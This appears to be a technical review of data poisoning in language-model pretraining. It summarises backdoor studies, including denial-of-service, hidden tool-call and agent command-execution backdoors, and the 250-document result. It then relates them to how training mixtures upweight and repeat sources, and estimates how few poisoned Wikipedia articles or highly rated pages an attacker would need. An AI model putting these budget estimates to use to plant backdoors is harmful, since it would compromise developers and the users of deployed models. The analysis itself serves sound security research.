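# Data Poisoning Through Upweighted Sources and Late Annealing Phases in Language Model Training

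## Poisoned training data and the 250-document result

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and developers train it in stages. The first and by far the longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a corpus of text, most of it from the public web, to predict each token from the tokens before it. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or a piece of a word, and pretraining corpora now hold trillions of them. At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training algorithm calculates how to change each of the network's weights to make that text more probable, then moves the weights a little in that direction. The learning rate scales how far they move. Developers usually raise it briefly at the start of pretraining and lower it again before the end.

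A pretrained model continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a good one through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good attempts. Post-training datasets are comparatively small, and companies often check them by hand, but a pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read. Anyone can edit an encyclopaedia article or publish a web page, and some of that text will end up in training data.

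A poisoned document is a training text that an attacker wrote or altered to change what the model learns. Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Backdoors suit attackers because the model still passes ordinary tests, which do not contain the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. Each time the model trains on a given document counts as one exposure, so a document used three times in training gives three exposures.

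### The percentage view

Until late 2025, researchers usually stated an attacker's needs as a percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did so in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which reports the first experiments that poisoned language models during pretraining and then followed them through post-training. Their attacker can insert documents with any content, up to 0.1% of the pretraining tokens in most runs, or a billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus. The attacker does not know the model's architecture and cannot alter post-training or control the order of the training documents. The team inserted the poison at random positions.

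They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from the open Dolma corpus. They then gave each model standard post-training and tested four attacks. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish (a denial of service), another made it repeat the private contents of its prompt, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and biased the model's comparisons of products or facts for every user. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, every attack except the harmful-compliance backdoor had a measurable effect after post-training.

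Denial of service was the most potent of the four attacks. Poisoned models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish and behaved like clean models on prompts without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues therefore used this attack to look for the lowest poisoning rate that still worked, cutting the rate tenfold at a time. The attack did about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%. At 0.0001% the effect was no longer clear.

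If attackers must poison percentages like these, larger models should be harder to attack. Developers who follow the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a larger model has a larger training corpus, and an attacker must write and place more text to make up the same share of it.

But the experiment could not test that view, because the share of poisoned data never varied independently of the amount. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% meant a million poisoned tokens regardless of model size.

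### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by holding the number fixed while the clean corpus grew. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus, at random points throughout training. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each poison count in each of the eight combinations of model and corpus size.

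The threat model is close to Zhang and colleagues', except that the attacker can alter a fixed number of training examples rather than a percentage of them. The attacker wants the behaviour to appear with the trigger and the model to stay normal without it. The team chose the denial-of-service backdoor because researchers can measure gibberish after pretraining alone, whereas a backdoor against refusals shows up only once post-training has taught the model to refuse.

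The team measured the backdoor's success in these runs by perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model assigns to the average token. Perplexity is low for coherent text and very high for random text. They sampled continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the perplexity of the two sets differed by more than 50.

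With either 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size and on every corpus, and the gap in perplexity ended above 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with the older budget of 0.1%, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter and documents of the same length.

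| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, assuming that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data overstates the amount of poisoned data needed by a factor of about 600, at least for this attack. The largest model trained on about a billion tokens of clean text between poisoned documents, compared with about 48 million for the smallest, and the longer gaps made no visible difference.

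Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough, but they tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the true threshold for this backdoor could lie anywhere in that range. Documents also may not be the right unit, since neither this study nor the earlier one by Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the poisoned documents as a separate factor. Zhang and colleagues' lowest clearly successful poisoning rate, 0.001%, amounts to a million tokens, and their result at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, was unclear. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000. The two studies' results are therefore close in tokens but far apart in documents, because the earlier poisons were short chats and a million tokens would hold thousands of them. The comparison is loose, since Zhang and colleagues measured their results after post-training.

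A second set of experiments tested more directly whether the backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training data. The team resumed pretraining from the halfway point of the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model family with published intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training). This backdoor was meant to make the model switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, which requires coherent text, whereas the gibberish attack only requires the output to break down. The team varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. Runs at different rates reached similar ASR after the same number of poisoned samples, though this took longer at lower rates.

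Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Frequency made little difference, but with denser batches the model had to see more poisoned samples before the attack worked. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses many samples in one update. They expect the effect to be irrelevant to realistic attacks. That seems right for poison scattered across a web corpus, since even the 10% setting puts about a hundred poisoned samples into a batch of 1,024. The effect could matter more where a developer's schedule groups documents from one source together.

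The number of poisoned examples also determined the attack's success in fine-tuning, where the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on datasets with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. With the language-switching backdoor, GPT-3.5-turbo passed 80% ASR at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. In the simple formulas the team fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given ASR grew roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the dataset. At that rate, an attacker needs only a handful of extra examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold. The formula fitted to the Pythia runs did not include dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same range, so the exact form deserves little weight, but "near-constant" is a fair description of the number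 of poisoned examples needed.

Two features of the main runs limit how far this near-constant-number result reaches. The first is that the team spread the poison evenly over the whole of training, so that some of it arrived at every learning rate the schedule passed through. The second is that each poisoned document gave one exposure. In these runs 250 documents and 250 exposures are the same thing, and the data cannot show which of the two the attacker needs. (Smaller experiments by the same team moved the poison to the start or end of fine-tuning, or changed the learning rate, and the count did not always survive those changes.)

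### Where the count holds and where it does not

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls (requests to outside software), provides the most direct confirmation so far, though again in fine-tuning. It reports 161 runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the required ASR of 90%, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned examples here too, not their share, but the number needed was about ten times what GPT-3.5-turbo had needed to learn to switch languages. This number can vary with the model, the behaviour and the training set-up, even if it stays constant as the dataset grows.

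Other outcomes follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage that poison does to a model's performance on clean text, with no backdoor involved. They define

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1,

where ε is the poisoning rate and both models predict the same clean text. In their pretraining runs Δ was close to a power law, Cε^a, with an exponent *a* that was not a whole number and that drifted with model size and training time. An attacker who wants to make a model generally worse would therefore have to keep up with the corpus. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, likewise found that the percentage decides, and not the count, in a fine-tuning attack that covertly warms a model towards a chosen person, country or religion.

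Newer work on shifting a model's opinions through pretraining data also measures poison as a share of the data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) injected text into public discussions in the training data to favour one entity over another. A clean model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity 55.3% of the time, and this rose to 58.3%, 64.8% and 73.9% when poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens. At a given model size, the absolute amount of poison rises with its share, so we can't tell from these results which of the two matters. The effect did grow with each increase in poison, with no sign of a plateau.

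The number of poisoned documents needed may be nearly constant only for backdoors with a distinctive trigger. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned documents. Changing a model's opinion of a well-known country or product may be different, because the clean corpus contains plenty of text that contradicts the poisoned opinion. This explanation is an inference from the studies' results, and none of them was designed to test it.

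Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model had written under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. The model never answered in German when trained on these lists alone. After the team added 100,000 clean lists, whose prompts had other names or no name, it answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

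Their explanation is that the poisoned set always pairs the trigger with the task, so nothing in it teaches the model to make the new behaviour depend on the trigger. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger provide the missing contrast. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. Whether anything similar happens in pretraining is unknown. The clean data worked best when it closely matched the poison in task and format, and unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own, so a web corpus may or may not provide the right kind of contrast. Even so, the experiment undermines the assumption that clean text only dilutes the poison.

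Souly and colleagues left open whether harder behaviours need more than 250 poisoned documents, and they did not show that their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same caution, noting that the demonstrated behaviour was producing gibberish, that the largest model was far smaller than frontier models, and that a policy for smuggling out private data would be much more complex to install.

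Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this point in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then post-trained them as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or roughly half a million documents in these 100-billion-token corpora, the 4-billion-parameter agent reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.7% with a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests and 10.5% with a rare string. This measure favors the attacker because a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts works.

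The final ASR was 0% in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, and between 0% and 1.4% with 2,500. This does not refute Souly and colleagues' earlier finding, because the behaviour here was harder to teach and the agents had also gone through full post-training before the final test. It does mean that 250 is not a reliable estimate of how many poisoned documents it takes to put a dangerous backdoor in a deployed agent.

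The same experiments offer a rough test of whether the number of poisoned documents needed for the harder behaviour stays constant across model sizes. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the final ASR was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on a corpus in proportion to its size. These figures suggest that a fixed number of documents does not have the same effect at every size. But each comes from a single run, and results varied widely when Hu and colleagues repeated runs. One configuration at the 0.1% rate ended anywhere from 24% to 84% depending on the random seed. The near-constant-number result has held up for simple triggered behaviours, but there is not yet enough data to say whether it holds for complex ones.

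Theory partly explains this. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solved a small model in which a single artificial neuron learns to separate two classes of data. An attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and relabels those examples as the other. If the network's internal features stay frozen during training, the trigger strength needed to reach a given ASR grows as π^(−1/2) as π shrinks, so cutting the poisoned fraction a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, the neuron can develop a detector for the trigger. The required strength then grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times as strong. In experiments on small image datasets, networks that learn their features were also easier to backdoor than networks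 with frozen features.

The formula still depends on the poisoned fraction, though more weakly. Between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, each trained on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, that fraction fell by a factor of about 22. According to the formula, the trigger would have to be roughly twice as strong to compensate, but the team used the same kind of poison throughout and saw no loss of effectiveness. The theory explains why dilution should hurt an attacker less than simpler models predict, but only partly explains why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant in large language models.

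All of this pretraining work scatters the poison at random and leaves out developers' choices about the order and frequency of training text. Developers repeat some sources several times because they consider them good, and save some of the best text for a final phase in which the learning rate falls. Hu and colleagues note that such late phases are increasingly common and say it is unknown whether poison persists differently in them. Repetition might reduce the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. If the total number of exposures matters, 84 poisoned documents in a source that the model sees three times would supply the required 250. A late exposure might have more effect than an early one because less training follows to weaken its effect, or it might have less because the weights are by then changing in smaller steps.

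## How training recipes give some sources extra weight

How often a model trains on a poisoned document depends on the data mixture, which is the share of training tokens that developers draw from each source. A mixture might take three quarters of its tokens from crawled web pages and the rest from code, scientific papers, mathematics and encyclopedias. Developers can upweight a source, which means making its share of the training tokens larger than its share of the available text.

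### Source epochs

Suppose a training run uses *T* tokens in total, a source holds *D* tokens, and developers draw a share *w* of the training tokens from it. The model then trains on *w* × *T* tokens from that source. Dividing by the source's size gives the source epochs, the average number of times the model sees each of its documents:

*e* = *w* × *T* / *D*

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes experiments that mixed a knowledge-dense dataset of less than a billion tokens with more than a trillion tokens of web text. The small dataset usually had too little text to fill its share of the mixture, so the researchers made *e* copies of it, with *e* above one. The web corpus had more than enough, so they drew a random subset of it and shuffled everything together. For the web text, *e* is below one and is the probability that the model sees a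 given page.

The ratio of two sources' epochs is (*w*₁/*D*₁) ÷ (*w*₂/*D*₂), because *T* cancels. Training longer on the same text therefore shows the model every document more times but does not change the relative advantage of a favoured source.

If developers weight every source in proportion to its size, all sources get the same *e* and none has an advantage. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes such a recipe for a training run that outsiders can fully audit. The developers combined about 450 billion tokens from four public collections and trained on 400 billion, so each source completed 0.89 epochs and no document came up twice. Two of the collections, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, are filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the developers did not remove near-duplicates between them. The model could therefore still see a page twice if it was in both.

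### Mixtures of named sources

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists the full training mixture for a run of 300 billion tokens. The table adds each source's share of the available text and the number of epochs calculated with the formula.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Weight in the mixture | Epochs as printed | Epochs by the formula |
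|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Rounding in the printed weights and sizes explains the small differences between the last two columns, including the one for Wikipedia, but it cannot explain the difference for WebText2.

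According to the published figures, the model saw the average Wikipedia article 3.4 times during training and the average crawled page 0.44 times, a ratio of about 7.7. OpenAI's researchers judged whole sources and sampled the ones they considered better more often, accepting a little overfitting as a result. WebText2 got its weight because of Reddit users' votes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes it as a collection of pages linked from Reddit that received at least three karma, the site's measure of votes. Books did not always get extra weight. Books2 got fewer tokens than its size would have given it, and its text was seen about as often as the crawled pages.

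A developer can also choose how many epochs of a source to train on, then calculate the weight from that. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on DeepMind's Gopher, reports that the team wanted one full epoch of Wikipedia, so they set its weight at 2%. They gave GitHub code 3% because they wanted the training data to be mainly text with some code. To divide the remaining 95%, they trained models on different combinations of books, news and two web corpora, and kept the combination that did well across their test tasks.

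Other early collections also combined named sources, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and books. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives the Pile and RedPajama as examples. The training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, also added selected sites to crawled text. As training runs grew to trillions of tokens, developers came to rely mostly on the crawl, and large open corpora such as FineWeb and DCLM now contain only crawled text. Developers still often add sites like Wikipedia, but in small amounts.

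The formula shows why the old weights became impractical as training runs grew. One recent open corpus holds 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. A run of 5.93 trillion tokens would have to repeat that text 48 times for it to reach 3% of the total, Wikipedia's share of GPT-3's mixture.

### Weights within web text

Because most of the text comes from one crawl, developers now choose among pages more than among sources. The simplest method is a filter, which gives some pages a weight of zero. Wettig and colleagues divided the crawl into domains, using small classifiers to label each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing.

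To find good weights for these domains, they trained 512 small models on different mixtures and fitted a statistical model that predicts test results from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted results, allowing no domain more than 6.5 times its natural share. The best mixture depended heavily on the test. Mixtures tuned for MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, favoured science and technology, while those tuned for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, favoured tutorials and pages on home and hobbies. In models with a billion parameters, mixing by topic and format raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.6%. Combining it with a filter for educational quality raised accuracy from the filter's 54.2% to 56.2%.

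Other algorithms set weights automatically too, and some keep changing them during training. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested DoReMi, which uses a small proxy model to calculate fixed weights before the main run, and ODM, which adjusts the weights during the run. Both improved on the default proportions in pretraining a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the weights change, *e* is the total number of tokens drawn from a source over the whole run, divided by *D*, and even the developer does not know *e* in advance.

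### Quality-aware upsampling in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the Allen Institute for AI weights web pages by quality. The institute released the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with their training data. The main pretraining stage used up to 5.93 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.31 trillion, and 76% of the tokens came from crawled pages.

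The team first removed duplicates, cutting 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. They knew this would discard a weak sign of a page's quality, the number of copies it has. But they wanted to start with as little repetition as possible and then repeat only good pages.

Two classifiers then labelled every page. One assigned it to one of the 24 topics. The team had trained the other to distinguish chat-assistant data and forum explanations from ordinary web text, and used it to score each page's quality. A high score therefore means that a page resembles the chat-assistant data and forum explanations, not that it is accurate or comes from a particular kind of author. Within each topic, the team ranked the pages by score and divided them into 20 buckets of 5% each, for a total of 480.

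The team next decided how much text to take from each topic. They trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, fitted a formula to predict the score on each test task, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. They avoided repeating any topic or source more than about four to seven times. The resulting mixture gave science, mathematics, technology and software development far more weight than they have on the web.

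Finally, the team spread each topic's allotment over its quality buckets with a repetition curve. Let *x* be a page's quality percentile within its topic, from 0 to 1. The curve gives the number of copies *f*(*x*):

*f*(*x*) = 0 for *x* < *a*

*f*(*x*) = *C* (*x* − *a*)^*p* exp(λ(*x* − *a*)) for *x* ≥ *a*

They set *a* to 0.4, which discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages. Above that point, the number of copies rises with the score, and *p* and λ control how steeply. If the topic has *X* tokens and should contribute *Z* to the mixture, the average height of the curve must equal *Z*/*X*. The average over the top bucket must be at most seven, a limit the team found by experiment. A numerical search finds values of *C*, *p* and λ that meet these conditions. Each bucket's repetition rate is the average height of the curve across that bucket.

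In Ettinger and colleagues' example curve, the top 5% of pages appear seven times. If the average for that topic were one copy per page, those pages would supply 35% of the topic's training tokens.

The team compared the method with flat filtering, which keeps all pages above a cut-off and treats them alike. They trained each one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, repeating the data as often as a full run that needs 4.51 trillion tokens of web text would. A stricter cut-off leaves less text, so more of it must be repeated. For example, the best 5% of the web pool holds about 0.41 trillion tokens, which a full run would have to use 11 times. The scores in the table are in bits per byte, which measure how badly a model predicts the correct answers, so lower is better.

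| Selection | Repetition | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 times | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 times | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 times | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 times | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Quality-aware upsampling | varies with quality | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Upsampling beat every cut-off on all three groups of tasks, most clearly in mathematics and code. This may be because a loose filter admits too many weak pages and a strict one makes training repeat the same good pages too often, while a curve can avoid both problems. The models were small, and the comparison does not show which feature of the curve matters most. In another test at the same model size, combining the curve with topic weights worked better than using either alone.

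For a poisoned document, the classifier's score can matter more than the reputation of the site it sits on. Olmo 3's mixture holds 4.51 trillion of the 8.14 trillion web tokens in the pool, an average of 0.55 epochs. A page with seven copies would get nearly 13 times that average, a larger advantage than GPT-3's mixture gave Wikipedia over the crawl. A page scoring in the bottom 40% of its topic would get no exposures. At seven copies each, 36 poisoned documents would provide about 250 exposures, if repeated copies count in full.

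*K2-V2* (2025), the LLM360 project's report on a 70-billion-parameter model, describes the opposite use of duplicates. Its developers also removed copies from the crawl, but they counted them and gave widely copied pages more weight. A page found two to five times got an upsampling weight of 3. The weight rose to 5 for up to 100 copies, 8 for up to 1,000, and 10 beyond that. The team chose these values by rule of thumb, with some guidance from small experiments.

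The team's own analysis shows that the number of copies is an imperfect guide to quality. Groups of a thousand or more near-identical pages got the highest weight, and they typically contained legal disclaimers, terms and conditions, and other template text. This probably did little harm, since such pages made up less than 0.01% of the mixture. Still, how often the model sees a page depends on how much other people have copied it in the K2-V2 recipe, while in Olmo 3 it depends on a classifier.

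Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work that found rapidly diminishing returns from repeating a document more than a handful of times as one reason for deduplicating. Developers therefore have a reason to keep repetition low, even for sources they rate highly. Low repetition also limits how many exposures an attacker can gain from a single document.

### Code, mathematics, books and encyclopedias

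Named sources still matter outside the general crawl. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent detailed example, Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter model that a German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens. The table compares its main pretraining stage with those of Olmo 3 and K2-V2. Percentages are shares of the training mixture, and epochs are included where they can be calculated from the published figures.

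| Type of text | Olmo 3 | K2-V2 | Soofi S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.9%, 3.0 epochs | 14.2% | 14.6%, about 2.6 epochs for non-synthetic code |
| Mathematics | 2.6%, 4.5 epochs | 3.0% | 6.0%, about 3.5 epochs for the main web collection |
| Papers and other academic documents | 14.4%, 0.8 epochs for PDFs and 2.4 for arXiv papers | 4.4% | 8.0%, including encyclopedias |
| Encyclopedias | 0.04%, 0.7 epochs | 0.9%, plus 0.9% for an extended version | included above |

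The Olmo 3 epochs are each source's tokens in the mixture divided by its tokens in the pool. They apply to the smaller model. The larger model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, so its epochs are about 7% lower. The Soofi S team planned a mixture of 23 trillion tokens but used 20 trillion, so the actual epochs are about 13% below the planned ones. Droste and colleagues also warn that they took each source's size from its public description, and that these descriptions count tokens in different ways.

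Code and mathematics get the most consistent extra weight. Olmo 3's developers used educational code from GitHub three times on average and mathematical web pages 4.5 times. They repeated Python more than Java because their search for a good mixture favoured it. A page in the mathematics collection appeared in training about eight times as often as the average crawled page, which is close to Wikipedia's advantage in GPT-3.

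The largest code source in Soofi S is 428 billion tokens from ordinary web pages that contain code, such as tutorials, question threads and blog posts. The team planned to use it three times, the same as the curated repository code. They excluded medium-quality general web text and repeated the better tiers two to six times. The highest figure they mention is 8.4 planned epochs, for the best tenth of a German web crawl, because good German text was scarce.

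Wikipedia's weight varies much more across recipes. In Olmo 3's pool, Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute 6.67 million of 9.97 billion documents, or 0.067%. Training used only about two thirds of their text, so an article got barely more exposure than the average crawled page. Ettinger and colleagues explain that small but valuable sources may have little effect at this scale and are better saved for mid-training, the stage between general pretraining and post-training.

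K2-V2's developers gave Wikipedia between five and six times the weight of ordinary crawled text, relative to its word count, and about one and a half times the weight of the pages their filter rated best. These ratios are rough because the Wikipedia collection covers many languages, and some need more tokens per word than others. An attacker could not assume that every developer upweights Wikipedia, since the main stage of Olmo 3's training did not.

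Training recipes rarely list textbooks as a separate source. K2-V2's mathematics data includes a set of about 4,000 textbooks and lecture notes, but it contains only 42 million tokens. Most book-like text now comes from PDFs gathered from the web. Academic PDFs are the second-largest source in Olmo 3, at 13.6% of tokens, but the model was trained on them less than once on average.

A single source's epoch count can also understate how often a model sees a text, because the same text may enter the mixture in several forms and the count doesn't capture that repetition. K2-V2's code data contains the same files in three versions: unchanged, with passages moved to teach the model to fill gaps, and grouped by project. Its synthetic question-and-answer data repeats the full text of selected web pages before the questions. The extended version of Wikipedia adds to each article the opening summaries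 of the articles it links to, so an article's summary can recur once for each article that links to it.

For Soofi S, Droste and colleagues mixed all categories evenly at the batch level, so repeats of a document would have been scattered through the stage and seldom seen together. A recipe like this is therefore unlikely to produce the dense batches that made poisoned samples less effective in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

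### What developers disclose

These calculations are possible because a few developers published their mixtures. Droste and colleagues observe that most releases provide the model's weights and little more than a total token count. The total gives *T* in the formula, but without *w* and *D* nobody outside the company can calculate the epochs of any source. Ettinger and colleagues note that the open-weight models most used in reinforcement learning research come without their pretraining or mid-training data. Some companies publish more. Nvidia has released large parts of its pretraining data and the broad composition of the mixture for Nemotron 3 Nano, the model whose design Soofi S follows.

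OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose less about the training data for their current flagship commercial models than OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020. They publish no table that lists each source with its size, weight and number of epochs. They also keep their quality classifiers, cut-offs and repetition curves private, and Olmo 3 suggests that these can affect how often a model trains on a page more than the page's source does. The public therefore can't tell whether such a model is trained on a Wikipedia article once, ten times or not at all.

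When a model's training mixture is secret, open recipes are the best available substitute. Developers of closed models face the same shortage of good text and probably also repeat what they consider their best data, but this is an inference. Open recipes also vary widely, with Wikipedia's share more than twenty times larger in K2-V2 than in Olmo 3, so they can't be used to determine a closed model's exact weights.

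## Whether repeated copies count as separate poisons

GPT-3 was trained on the average Wikipedia article nearly eight times as often as on the average crawled page. If a second exposure to the same poisoned document has as much effect as a first exposure to a new one, an attacker would need only about an eighth as many poisoned documents in Wikipedia as on the open web. No published pretraining experiment appears to have tested that assumption.

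### An effective count

Suppose an attacker has *n* poisoned documents in a source, and the model trains on that source for *e* epochs. The effective count adds up the exposures from every source, with a discount for repetition:

*N* = Σ *n* × *e* × *r*

The discount *r*, which lies between 0 and 1, is how much the average exposure to a poisoned document counts compared with exposure to one the model has never seen. If the model trains on less than one epoch of a source, no documents repeat and *r* is 1.

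Suppose *r* = 1 everywhere and the attack works once *N* reaches 250, the smallest number of documents with which Souly and colleagues succeeded. With GPT-3's weights, the attacker would need about 74 poisoned Wikipedia articles (250 ÷ 3.4) or about 568 poisoned crawled pages (250 ÷ 0.44). A combination, such as 60 articles and 105 crawled pages, would also work. The figure for crawled pages is an average, because each page has only a 44% chance of entering the training data. If those chances are independent, 568 pages would usually give between 226 and 274 exposures.

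With *r* below 1, the attacker needs more Wikipedia articles. But *r* cannot fall to zero there, since the first exposure to each article is not a repeat. If η is the average worth of each later exposure, then

*r* = (1 + (*e* − 1)η) ÷ *e*

The table shows the results for GPT-3's Wikipedia articles and for a page with seven copies, the maximum on Olmo 3's example curve.

| Worth of each repeat (η) | *r* for Wikipedia in GPT-3 | Wikipedia articles needed | Pages needed at seven copies each |
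|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 74 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 79 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 114 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 202 | 156 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 250 | 250 |

These calculations all rest on an untested assumption. They also apply a threshold from models with at most 13 billion parameters to one with 175 billion.

A favoured source gives an attacker two separate advantages. Even if repeats had no effect, 250 Wikipedia articles would have the same effect as 568 crawled pages, because more than half of the crawled pages never reach the model. This advantage does not depend on *r*, and it disappears in a recipe that uses every crawled page at least once. The second comes from repetition. It shrinks slowly at first as repeats lose value, so an attacker whose repeats were worth half as much as fresh exposures would still need only 114 articles.

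### Why deduplication leaves these copies in place

A model can see the same document seven times even though developers remove copies from their training data. Developers normally deduplicate the collected text first and then decide how often to repeat each source or page, as Olmo 3's team did. Upsampling therefore deliberately restores some of the repetition that deduplication removed, but only for selected text. Deduplicating again after mixing would undo the weights.

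In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) relied on the same order for their memorisation experiments. They started from DCLM, a crawled corpus that its makers had already deduplicated, then inserted chosen texts up to 256 times, with no later step to remove the copies.

For an attacker, copies made before collection therefore have very different effects from copies the developer makes. Deduplication would probably reduce seven identical pages on seven websites to one document, but the developer could repeat a single page seven times if a quality classifier rates it highly. K2-V2 is a partial exception because its developers gave documents extra weight based on how many copies they had found. Even aggressively deduplicated corpora keep some repetition, as Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) note in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*.

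### What models learn from repeated text

Most research on repetition asks how far developers can stretch a limited supply of good text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models on repeated data and fitted a formula for its value. If a corpus has *U* unique tokens and the model trains on it for *E* epochs, the formula treats the run as equivalent to one on this many fresh tokens:

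*D′* = *U* + *U* *R*\* (1 − exp(−(*E* − 1) ÷ *R*\*))

The constant *R*\* controls how quickly repeats lose their value. Early repeats count almost in full, and later ones add progressively less. *D′* never exceeds (1 + *R*\*) × *U*, however long training continues. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) states this limit explicitly when it adopts the formula. If poison followed the same law, repeating a small set of poisoned documents could increase their effect only up to a limit.

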